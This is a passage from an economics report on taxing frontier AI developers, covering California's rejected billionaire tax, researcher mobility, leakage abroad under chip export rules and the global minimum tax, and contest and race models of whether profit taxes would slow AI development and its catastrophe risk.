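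The residence date was ten months before the vote, so billionaires couldn't wait for the result and then leave to avoid the tax. But the union announced the plan about two months before that date, which gave them time to move. The California Budget Center also expected a court challenge to the use of a past date.

Fortune (2026) counted six prominent billionaires who publicly announced that they had left California before January 1, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Uber cofounder Travis Kalanick made a house he already owned in Austin his main home two weeks before the cutoff, according to *Billionaire Uber cofounder Travis Kalanick moved to Texas* (Lake, 2026). Palmer Luckey, who cofounded the defense company Anduril, opposed the tax but stayed in California, according to *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California* (Burleigh, 2026).

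Six people are about 2 percent of California's roughly 250 billionaires. But Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, calculate that confirmed departures removed 28.6 percent of the wealth the state could have taxed. Lake's *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (2026) estimates that Page alone would have avoided nearly $15 billion. At the tax's 5 percent rate, that implies a fortune of about $300 billion. The mobility elasticity at that rate would be about 0.5 if measured by the number of billionaires and nearly 6 if measured by their wealth. These figures are rough because the head count and the wealth estimate may not cover the same people, and some of those people might have moved without the tax.

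Even the departures were in dispute. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, wrote in a July revision that Page and Brin were still considering leaving. Saez had advised the measure's supporters on its design. The estimates of what the tax would do to the state's budget were far apart:

| Estimate | Revenue from the tax | Effect on income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues | About $100 billion | Comparatively minor |
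| California's Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions of dollars | A loss of less than $1 billion a year |
| Jaros and Rauh | About $30 billion | Losses that outweigh the revenue by $38.9 billion in present value |

People leaving the state explain less than half of the revenue gap. The critics' summary, libertylensecon's *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, starts from $94.2 billion after removing real estate and people who had left earlier. If further departures reduced that by 28.6 percent, about $67 billion would remain. Most of the remaining drop to $30 billion seems to come from the chance that billionaires would win in court.

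Whether the state would have lost money overall depends on how much income tax it would have lost and for how long. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $30 billion is worth $1.2 billion a year forever, so a permanent loss below the Legislative Analyst's limit of $1 billion a year would not have canceled out the $30 billion. But a loss that started at $600 million a year and grew by 2 percent annually would have. The tax's designers objected that the critics assumed losses that wouldn't last (Lin, 2026, *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall into a $39 billion loss*).

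In November 2026, California voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one and that the union plans to try again in 2028. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) reports that voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact. But they made higher income tax rates permanent for the top 2 percent of earners, according to *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026). Highly paid AI researchers will owe those rates while they live in the state.

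### A founder's home and a company's laboratory

A founder can move without moving any of the company's work. Larry Page, for example, can live in Miami while Google's researchers stay in California. Boll and colleagues point out that California's corporate tax depends on a company's sales to Californians, so the state collects the same corporate tax wherever the owners live.

California does lose a departing founder's personal income tax, but this can be small compared with the founder's fortune. Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay. California could lose more later if the founder starts or funds a new company in Florida or Texas. Both sides' estimates cover only tax revenue, so they leave out the loss of that company.

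Most researchers can't so easily live in one place and work in another. If they move, their research usually moves with them, and a developer that loses enough researchers may open a laboratory where they went.

### What else moves AI researchers

The United States may have the most to lose from higher taxes on researchers, because so many of its AI researchers are foreign. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which covers authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. If AI researchers resemble other inventors, those from abroad would respond to taxes much more than Americans would.

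Researchers and founders can move in response to taxes only if another country will let them in. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, its inventors could rarely emigrate, and Akcigit and colleagues found no link between tax rates and where top Russian inventors lived. After 1991, the elasticity for the top 1 percent was about 1.2. Stricter American visa rules could therefore push out more researchers than a moderate tax increase would, and easier visas elsewhere could make researchers more sensitive to American taxes.

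Having colleagues nearby also makes people less likely to move for tax reasons. Inventors were much less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their employer did a large share of its research there. This effect should be strong in frontier AI, because a researcher who leaves a leading developer also loses access to the computing power needed to train the largest models, which no personal tax saving could replace. However, inventors at multinational companies responded more to tax differences, probably because they could transfer to another office. Researchers at an AI developer with laboratories in several countries can likewise transfer without losing access to that computing power.

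### What would settle the size of the response

Much of what AI developers do is not patented, so tax and payroll records would be a better source than patents if they showed each researcher's employer, nationality and place of work. Countries that offer tax breaks to high-earning newcomers could then repeat the Danish comparison for AI researchers alone. If the number of foreign AI researchers just above the pay threshold rose several times over while the number just below it stayed flat, their response to taxes would be similar to that of footballers. A 50% increase above the threshold would be closer to the response of other professionals.

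California offers a smaller test. If the billionaires who left return now that voters have rejected the tax, the tax was probably why they left. If they stay away, they may fear the 2028 measure or may have wanted to leave anyway. Tracking where these founders invest over the next few years would also show whether new companies follow them.

Studies of a profits tax need to measure how many AI researchers change employers when their shares lose value relative to an untaxed rival's. If a new tax lowered Anthropic's share price, for example, economists could track how many of the company's staff left, where they went and whether they stayed in AI.

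## Whether one country's rent tax would move frontier AI development abroad

If the United States taxed AI rents on its own, some development might reappear in countries without the tax, which economists call leakage. If the tax removed 10 units of AI development from the United States and caused 4 units to appear abroad, leakage would be 40 percent and total world development would fall by 6 units.

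Those 4 units can appear in two ways. A developer can move a laboratory or a training run abroad, or it can cancel the work and fall behind foreign rivals that don't owe the tax. A count of departures would miss the second kind of leakage, because no company has moved. If a developer keeps its researchers and computers in the United States and only reports its profit in a foreign subsidiary, the government loses revenue but there is no leakage.

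A tax with a higher leakage rate can do less harm. A Brown tax leaves every worthwhile project profitable, so the projects a country loses under it are mostly ones that move abroad. If it drives out 2 units of development and 1.9 of them reappear abroad, the leakage rate is 95 percent. A tax on receipts might remove 10 units, of which 4 reappear abroad. Its leakage rate is only 40 percent, but the home country loses five times as much development and other countries gain about twice as much.

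No government has yet taxed the rents of frontier AI developers, so nobody has measured how much development such a tax would move abroad. The likely amount depends on what developers need and how easily they can get it elsewhere.

### Moving the headquarters and the models

The United States taxes a company as American if it is incorporated there, wherever its managers work. Section 7874 of the tax code makes it hard for a company to lose that status. If a company reincorporates abroad and its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, the United States generally still taxes it as American. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, the government accepts the move but restricts some of the tax benefits. The main exception is for groups that already have at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country.

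A developer could get below those limits by merging with a foreign company, but few foreign companies are large enough for Anthropic, which was worth $1.5 trillion at its share sale. If it merged by exchanging shares, the partner would have to be worth more than $375 billion for Anthropic's shareholders to end up with less than 80 percent of the combined company, and more than $1 trillion for them to end up with less than 60 percent.

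Section 7874 doesn't apply to founders who start their companies abroad. A tax based on headquarters may therefore affect where people start new developers more than where existing ones are based.

Models are much easier to move. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created an export-control category for some models' weights, the numbers set during training, but in May the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. A new rule in November 2026 removed the category, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Copying a finished model abroad moves little development, though, because developing the next one still takes researchers and computing power.

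### Getting chips abroad

Most frontier developers outside China train their models on American-designed chips, and the US government restricts who can buy them. The November rule extends those restrictions to companies that rent chips. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS 2026).

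Suppliers now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold for significant computing power is about that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. An operator can't stay below it by spreading the work over several linked data centers, because the rule adds them together.

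The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it generally exempts companies with American headquarters. An American developer can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a license, but might need one if it moved its headquarters to Singapore.

The licenses that some countries need to buy American chips give developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. Suppose a developer earns a rent of 100 and would lose 15 of it to license delays if it moved its headquarters. A headquarters-based tax of 10 percent wouldn't make it leave, but a tax of 50 percent might. The developer could also avoid the delays by moving to Britain or Japan, which don't need these licenses.

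Leakage can also happen through the chip market, even if no developer moves abroad. Suppose American developers respond to a tax by canceling orders for 10,000 chips. If chip factories are working at full capacity, the makers will sell all 10,000 to other buyers. If the makers instead cut production by 6,000, other buyers will get 4,000. In either case, some of those buyers will be American companies that don't owe the tax, so not all of these chips will go abroad.

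Export controls limit how many of the chips can go to China. In January 2026, the US government began to review license applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. One condition caps the processing power of the exported chips at half of what goes to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If a tax led American customers to buy fewer of these chips, the cap on exports to China would fall too.

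### Electricity, staff, finance and customers

A developer that moves abroad can't take its grid connection with it, and a new site can take years to build. A developer that rents computing power can move when its contracts end, but the contracts can be long. Of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments, only $70 billion is due within a year. Unless its suppliers can provide the computing power from foreign sites, a tax passed now would for some time have little effect on where Anthropic does its computing.

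Researchers can move sooner. But a profits tax lowers the value of their shares in the company they work for wherever they live, so they are most likely to leave if an untaxed foreign developer can offer them enough computing power.

Finance is the most mobile input. An investment fund can sell its shares in an American developer and buy shares in a French one the same day. How much development follows the money depends on what else the recipient needs. More money will help the French developer expand if it has researchers and can buy chips, but a Chinese developer that can't get enough chips would gain less from it.

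Customers are the least mobile, although an American hospital might switch to a cheaper foreign supplier if only American developers pay the tax.

### Taxing developers where they sell

A government can decide what to tax by where a company has its headquarters, where it computes or where its customers are. Suppose a developer with American headquarters earns a rent of 100. It does 70 percent of its computing in the United States, and American customers provide 40 percent of its rent. The United States taxes rent at 50 percent, and other countries don't tax it:

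| Tax based on | Tax owed now | Tax after moving headquarters | Tax after moving computing | Does a foreign rival owe tax on sales to Americans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 50 | 0 | 50 | No |
| Computing | 35 | 35 | 0 | Only if it computes in the US |
| Sales | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |

A sales-based tax weakens the reason to move because the developer owes the same amount wherever it is based. It also protects domestic developers from losing business to foreign rivals because of the tax, since all developers pay the same tax on sales to Americans and none pay it on sales elsewhere.

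A threat by the developer to stop serving American customers wouldn't be very believable, because the developer earns 20 from them after tax and would earn nothing from them if it left. The threat would be more believable under a tax on revenue, which could exceed the developer's profit on those customers.

The United States would collect only 20 instead of 50, because it would not tax the rent from foreign customers. It would also need to tax AI according to who the final user is. Otherwise a developer could avoid the tax by selling to an Irish company that resells the service to Americans.

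Refunds would be awkward too. To make the tax neutral for a developer with 40 percent of its sales in the United States, the government would have to share in 40 percent of the developer's worldwide development costs. It would have to do the same for foreign developers, including unprofitable ones. Congress is unlikely to vote for refunds to a loss-making Chinese company, but without such refunds the tax could discourage risky projects wherever they are.

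### Wossnig's case for a levy on AI revenue

Wossnig argues for a sales-based levy from the perspective of a country like Britain, which buys most of its AI from foreign companies. In Wossnig's simulation, a 10 percent levy raises about 3.7 percent of national output whether all or only a fifth of the computing takes place in Britain. Wossnig acknowledges that this result follows from the levy's definition, since the calculation doesn't include the location of the servers.

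A more demanding version lets the AI company report some of its income from British customers in a low-tax country. As the company gets better at this, revenue from Britain's combined taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. Wossnig therefore recommends pairing the levy with rules against profit shifting.

In another version, the company deploys less capable AI in Britain as its after-tax rent falls. Revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40 percent, the highest rate tested, but output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level. That would be an enormous loss, but its size is very uncertain because Wossnig takes the strength of the response from studies of ordinary investment and caps the damage in each period. With the cap, the results also don't rule out that a high enough rate would reduce revenue.

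Wossnig concludes that the fear of driving AI abroad is justified for the United States but much less so for countries that import AI, such as Britain. This is because the United States is assumed to tax its own developers, while importing countries are assumed to tax sales to their customers. The United States also has many customers, and it would be as well protected as Britain if it taxed sales to them instead.

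A tax on revenue differs from a tax on rents. Wossnig mentions that Dario Amodei has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI models, which would take a fifth of Anthropic's adjusted profit.

Importing countries also face political opposition from the United States, which has treated digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies and threatened tariffs in return. Wossnig notes that Canada has repealed its tax and India has dropped a similar levy. The United States would find it harder to object if it taxed AI sales in the same way.

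### What the global minimum tax can prevent

Countries could also reduce leakage by agreeing on how much to tax. The most extensive such agreement so far is the global minimum tax of 15 percent, which countries began to apply in 2024. More than 65 countries had begun to implement it by October 2025, according to Commonwealth Bank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

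Three rules enforce the 15 percent minimum tax rate. If a country taxes a company's profit there at less than that rate, it can collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

In January 2026, the 147 countries in the negotiations agreed on a new arrangement for American companies. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that it exempts groups with an American parent from the second and third rules, on the grounds that US law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits adequately. According to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*, they still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned there. The exemption covers financial years from 2026, and the countries have promised to review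 the arrangement by 2029.

Suppose OpenAI reported $1 billion of profit in a country that taxed it at 5 percent. That country could collect another $100 million with its own top-up tax. If it didn't, no other country could collect that $100 million under the minimum tax, though the United States might tax some of the income under its own rules.

The minimum tax seems to have caused little disruption so far. WDEZ reports an OECD estimate that it raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD study, compared companies just above the tax's revenue threshold of €750 million with those just below it. The companies above it paid higher tax rates, but the study found limited evidence that the tax affected investment or employment. Companies near the threshold are far smaller than the leading AI developers, though, and a year is too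 short for many of them to have moved.

Guernsey has long attracted companies with low taxes. According to *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026), its treasury chief told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Multinationals have less reason to leave when many other countries apply the same minimum tax.

But they might not tolerate a much higher tax in one country. If the United States taxed rent at 50 percent and other countries taxed it at 15 percent, a developer with a fully mobile rent of 100 would save 35 by moving. Without the minimum, other countries could tax the rent at zero, and the developer would save 50. A 15 percent floor therefore reduces the incentive to move but still leaves countries plenty of room to compete for very profitable projects, whose location depends on the average tax rate.

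Countries can compete in other ways too. The 2026 agreement lets them offer some tax breaks based on a company's spending or production without triggering a top-up tax. The limit on these breaks depends on how much real activity the company has in the country, according to RegFollower. A limit based on activity suits data centers, which contain a lot of expensive equipment. Governments can also offer cheap land and electricity.

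### Windfall Trust's proposal for a global corporate tax

The nonprofit Windfall Trust wants to build on these agreements. Its paper *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that if one country alone taxed the largest companies more heavily, they would probably report their profits elsewhere. It proposes that countries raise the minimum rate together, perhaps to 25 percent, and let the countries where the companies' customers are tax more of the profit.

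The second part would expand a stalled plan known as Pillar One. Under that plan, countries would divide the right to tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profit above 10 percent of revenue, according to each country's share of sales. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of revenue, 10 percent of it from France, and $40 billion of profit. A quarter of the $30 billion above the threshold is $7.5 billion, so France could tax $750 million. Windfall Trust would gradually raise the portion from a quarter to as much as half, which would let France tax up to $1.5 billion.

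Both changes would reduce the reward for moving. With a 25 percent minimum, the developer in the earlier example would save 25 instead of 35 by leaving the United States. France could still tax the profit assigned to it wherever the developer went.

But neither part applies only to rent. For a company that spent heavily on research years earlier, a profit margin above 10 percent may be only a normal return or a quasi-rent. Windfall Trust also wants higher rates for companies with larger total profits, but a company that makes $100 billion on $2 trillion of capital earns only a 5 percent return, which may include no rent.

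Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25 percent minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year. The estimate starts from an OECD forecast that the 15 percent rate would raise $155 billion to $190 billion, well above the $90 billion to $124 billion that the OECD now estimates for the first year. The $400 billion figure may therefore also be too high, although some countries hadn't yet adopted the tax in that first year.

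The exemption for American groups is a bigger problem, because it covers most of the companies Windfall Trust has in mind. A higher minimum tax would apply to them abroad only in countries that chose to charge their own top-up taxes. Windfall Trust accepts that its plan is not realistic for 2026 and presents it as an option for governments after an economic crisis.

### The risk of losing a national lead

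Some opponents of AI taxes worry more about their country losing the lead in AI than about losing investment. Lautz and colleagues argue that if data centers moved abroad, broader AI investment could follow, eroding the United States' expected advantage. Researchers, suppliers and investors gather where the leading developers are, so a country that loses those developers may not get them back by repealing the tax.

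A country that taxed rents could lose its lead in AI even if no development moved abroad. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both take a year to produce each new generation of models. If a tax made each American generation take 10 percent longer, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months per generation and be gone after five generations. If the country with the best AI gains a lasting military advantage, losing the lead could matter far more than the tax revenue.

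This argument is persuasive against a tax that slows American developers but not their rivals. It is weaker against a tax with full refunds, which needn't slow developers and gives them money when they invest, and against a sales-based tax, which foreign developers owe on the same terms. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation said that any excise tax on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness. Bray suggested covering more digital services with value-added taxes instead, which, like a sales-based tax, depend on where customers are.

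The effect on the American lead also depends on whose developers gain. If an American developer trains its next model in Norway, the United States loses jobs and some tax revenue but still has a company at the frontier. Only expansion by a rival power's developers would threaten the lead in the way opponents fear, and the chip rules limit how much Chinese developers can expand. This argument would be weaker if Chinese companies learned to make enough advanced chips of their own.

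If a country's lead in AI benefits people who don't own shares in AI companies, the government could subsidize development by refunding a larger share of its costs than the share of profits it taxes. Leaving profits untaxed is a less precise way to protect the lead, because shareholders benefit whether or not their company spends the money on development.

### What would settle the rate of leakage

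Chipmakers' order books would be the most useful evidence. If American developers canceled orders after a tax, researchers could see whether chipmakers cut production or sold the chips to other buyers, and in which countries. They would have to account for changes in demand unrelated to the tax.

Researchers could also compare foreign developers with different access to chips. Suppose French and Japanese developers expanded after an American tax while Chinese ones, which the chip rules constrain, did not. That would suggest that access to chips largely determines how much rivals can expand, and that agreements with a few allies could prevent much of the leakage. If developers in all three countries grew no faster than before, the United States could probably tax rents on its own.

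The November rule can help show how much companies value being American, even without a new tax. American companies can generally install chips in Malaysia or Singapore without a license, while their foreign competitors can't. If foreign data center companies start moving their headquarters to the United States to get the same treatment, American status must be worth at least what the move costs them. If none do, developers would have less reason to stay in the United States under a tax based on headquarters.

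## Whether taxing profits would slow the race between AI developers

A tax on AI profits might not slow the race between developers, even if no development moved abroad. The effect depends on what developers can deduct. If refunds keep the tax from discouraging investment, it won't slow the race either.

### Three companies and one prize

Suppose three companies compete for a prize of $900 million. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and the losers don't get their money back. If one company spends x million dollars and the other two spend a total of y million, its expected profit in millions is 900x/(x + y) − x. It keeps spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar on average, so 900y/(x + y)² = 1. If all three spend the same amount, y is 2x and the left side becomes 200/x, so each spends $200 million. With n companies and a prize of V, each spends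 (n − 1)V/n², as Corchón shows in his survey *The theory of contests*.

Under a 50 percent profit tax, if every company can deduct its spending and the losers get refunds, each company keeps half of 900x/(x + y) − x. The same x maximizes this amount, so each company still spends $200 million.

If nobody can deduct anything, the prize is worth only $450 million to the winner, and each company spends $100 million.

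If only the winner can deduct its spending, the prize is worth $450 million plus half of what the winner spent. Each extra dollar a company spends also has a one-in-three chance of saving it 50 cents in tax. If x is each company's spending in millions of dollars, the companies stop spending more when 100/x + 1/9 + 1/6 = 1, which gives about $138 million each.

| 50% tax, by who can deduct | Each company spends | Each company's expected profit | Average tax revenue |
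|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $200m | $100m | $0 |
| Everyone, with refunds | $200m | $50m | $150m |
| Only the winner | $138m | $35m | $381m |
| Nobody | $100m | $50m | $450m |

As in the earlier contest between two teams, a neutral tax does not slow the race. The companies do worse when the winner can deduct its spending than when nobody can, because the deduction leads all of them to spend more.

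In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) study taxes on this kind of contest and on contests that the highest spender always wins. They find conditions under which a tax doesn't reduce effort, and conditions under which it raises revenue without lowering companies' profits.

A tax on spending achieves the second result in this example. If the government charges a dollar of tax for every dollar spent on the contest, each company spends $100 million and pays $100 million in tax. Its total cost is still $200 million and its chance of winning is still one in three, so it expects the same $100 million profit as before. The government collects $300 million that the companies would otherwise have spent trying to outdo one another.

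This reverses the ranking of the proposals in Congress. Taxes on compute or data center electricity are poor ways to tax rents, but they raise the cost of racing, so they could slow a race that a neutral tax would not affect. They would also raise the cost of serving customers, which uses the same chips.

### From spending to speed

Spending on AI also makes the technology arrive sooner, an effect that the model of a contest over a fixed prize leaves out. Economists have studied this effect in patent races. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), companies invest in research at the start, and only the first to succeed earns the reward. Baye and Hoppe's *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (2003) connects such races to contests like the one above.

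Suppose two companies race for an invention worth $900 million on the day it arrives, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Each $1 million a company invests adds 0.05 percentage points to its annual chance of success. Without a tax, each company will invest about $217 million, and the invention will take 4.6 years on average. A 50 percent tax with no deductions cuts each company's investment to $100 million and lengthens the average wait to ten years. If companies can instead deduct all their investment and receive refunds for the tax value of any losses, the average wait remains 4.6 years.

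In *Market structure and innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed how companies pay for research in Loury's model and found that two of Loury's conclusions no longer held. In their version, companies keep paying for research until one of them wins. More rivals then make each company spend more, whereas in Loury's version they make each company invest less. A full-refund tax is neutral in both versions, but a tax that drives some developers out might make the remaining ones slow down in Lee and Wilde's version or speed up in Loury's.

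### When the tax treats rivals differently

Two companies competing for the $900 million would spend $225 million each. If the government would take half of the prize from one company if it won, with no deductions, that company cuts its spending to $100 million. Its rival spends less too, $200 million, because it faces a weaker opponent. Total spending falls by a third, but the untaxed rival wins two times in three, and its expected profit rises from $225 million to $400 million.

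If the rival is in another country, the tax slows the race but also lowers the taxing country's chance of winning. Full refunds would restore the even odds, but each company would then spend $225 million again. One country acting alone can't use a profit tax to slow its own developers without also helping their rivals.

A tax can also treat companies within the same country unequally. Katz and Rosenberg (2000), in *Some Implications of Corporate Taxation for Rent-Seeking Activity*, find that corporate taxes considerably reduce spending on contests but favor established, profitable companies over new ones. Suppose an established company and a new one both face the 50 percent tax. The established company can deduct the cost of a failed attempt from its other profits, while the new one can deduct its costs only if it wins. The established company then spends about $221 million and the new one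 about $167 million, so the new one wins only 43 percent of the time. Google is in the position of the established company, and a specialist developer such as OpenAI is closer to that of the new one.

Katz and Rosenberg add that tax rules may keep new companies out. Corchón shows that fewer companies enter a contest when the prize is smaller or when they could earn more elsewhere. In the three-company example, a 50 percent tax without deductions would leave each company with only $50 million. If each could make $100 million doing something else, one would quit. The other two would then spend $112.5 million each, and total spending would fall from $600 million to $225 million.

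Even a tax with full refunds would make one company quit, unless the government also taxed what that company could earn elsewhere. Total spending would fall to $450 million, but the two remaining companies would each spend $225 million, up from $200 million. This would increase the danger if it comes from the leading developer's pace rather than the industry's total spending.

### Gan's formula for racing speed

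Gan models the speed and danger of the race together. Three developers each choose how much of their compute to use for research on more capable models. The race begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If there is no catastrophe, every developer ends up with a business worth B and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

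In this model, a developer will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least this much:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end, or Π/(Π + N × B). The formula measures danger by adding up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole race. Developers race faster when the required reduction is higher.

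The first term reflects impatience. Gan multiplies the discount rate by N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole because one developer will win it regardless.

In Gan's main example, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and the prize is worth three times B, so π is 0.5. The required reduction is 0.75 percent for impatience plus 7.5 percent for the prize, or about 8.3 percent a month. Developers put half their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

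Gan doesn't model a tax, so applying the formula to one is an inference. If a tax takes the same share of everything the developers end up with, Π and B shrink in proportion, so π stays at 0.5 and the race is as fast as before. If it takes two-thirds of the winner's prize, Π, and nothing else, Π falls from three times B to B, and π falls to 0.25. Gan reports a 49 percent chance of catastrophe at that value.

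| Tax | Prize's share of total value (π) | Required reduction in danger per month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one rate on all value | 0.50 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 50% of the winner's prize | 0.33 | 5.8% | Between 53% and 66% |
| Two-thirds of the winner's prize | 0.25 | 4.5% | 49% |
| All of the winner's prize | 0 | 0.75% | 12% |

The range for the 50 percent tax comes from cases in which Gan's required reduction is slightly lower or slightly higher.

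Suppose B is $1 trillion, so that before tax the winner has $4 trillion and each of the others has $1 trillion. A two-thirds tax on value above $1 trillion leaves the winner with $2 trillion, which is twice what each of the others has instead of four times. A two-thirds tax with no threshold leaves the winner with $1.33 trillion and each of the others with $0.33 trillion, so the ratio is still four to one. The earlier models of safety in a race also support a tax that only a runaway winner pays.

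These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The model also assumes that safety effort is fixed and that developers have no research costs to deduct, so it can't show what refunds would do.

The effect of removing the prize also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, removing the prize entirely would lower that chance to about 10 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and the neglect of shared danger are enough to explain the assumed speed without any prize. In that case, this model does not support taxing the winner.

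### Reasons to race that a tax doesn't reach

Founders may also want to win for fame, for influence over the technology, or because they think their own AI would be safer than a rival's. Suppose each of the three companies values winning at another $225 million for these reasons. Without a tax, each spends $250 million. A 50 percent tax with no deductions lowers this to $150 million, a smaller percentage fall than when the companies care only about profit.

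With full refunds, each company would spend $300 million. The government would pay half the cost of racing but couldn't take half of the fame, so the tax would speed up the race. A tax that is neutral for investors who want only money can therefore subsidize founders who want something else, such as fame. The tax would also raise nothing on average, because the three companies together would spend the entire $900 million.

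The same non-monetary motives make a tax on the winner less effective in Gan's model. If half of the prize's value isn't money, a two-thirds tax on the other half lowers π only to 0.4. The chance of catastrophe then falls to about 65 percent, rather than the 49 percent it would reach if the whole prize were money.

Developers might keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, once the market passes a critical size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

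For example, suppose that winning is worth $100 billion to each of three developers and that a disaster would cost each of them $100 billion, whoever caused it. If all three race, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If one drops out, the chance falls only to 28 percent. Ignoring what it spends, a developer expects to lose about $7 billion if it races and $28 billion if it drops out. A 50 percent tax on the prize raises the expected loss from racing to about $18 billion, so racing is still the better choice. Dropping out becomes better only if the tax exceeds about 91 percent. A smaller tax might still persuade developers to race more slowly.

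In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race equally hard however large the shared catastrophe is, because it cancels out when they compare moving now with waiting. Waiting is unattractive because of what they would lose by coming second. If they would lose profit, a tax that narrows the profit gap between first and second place could slow the race. But the paper also considers rivals who see the geopolitical loss from coming second as infinite, and no tax on profits would persuade them to wait.

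Governments may well accept grave risks to keep up with rivals in AI. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes the United States and China as accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. RAND models countries that weigh the advantage of moving first against dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war between great powers, and suggests their incentives will continue to favor acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. A government with these priorities would probably replace any money its windfall tax took from developers.

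### Money for safety

A tax could also leave developers with less to spend on safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) analyze a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute reduces the risk of disaster only if AI becomes sufficiently harder to keep safe as it becomes more capable.

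In their model, a tax that makes developers buy less compute improves safety if θ > α/β, where α is how strongly safety responds to compute, β is how strongly performance responds to compute, and θ is how much safety suffers when performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its compute for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the odds that it avoids a disaster fall by about 16 percent, so the tax would help. If θ is 0.5, those odds rise by about 19 percent, so the tax would do harm. Nobody has good estimates of θ for frontier models.

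Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer, because companies use part of them for safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. On this view, a windfall tax would be most likely to increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with only two or three leading developers.

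One solution is to let developers deduct what they spend on safety but not what they spend on capabilities. With a 50 percent tax rate and refunds for losses, this would halve the cost of safety research to developers without subsidizing capabilities work. But the two would be hard to tell apart, because some work serves both purposes and developers would have an incentive to describe ordinary reliability work as safety research.

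### Limiting speed directly

A government could instead limit how fast developers move. In Gan's main example, the rule that is best for the developers as a group would lower their research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is close to a halt. The race would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. A milder rule that delayed the finish by at most a year would leave a 47 percent chance:

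| Policy in Gan's model | Compute used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 50% | 75% |
| One developer cuts its research to 0.06% | 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Every developer puts 25% of its compute into safety | 75% | 54% |
| Two-thirds tax on the winner's prize (inferred) | 8% | 49% |
| Common limit, at most 12 months' delay | 8% | 47% |
| Common limit with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

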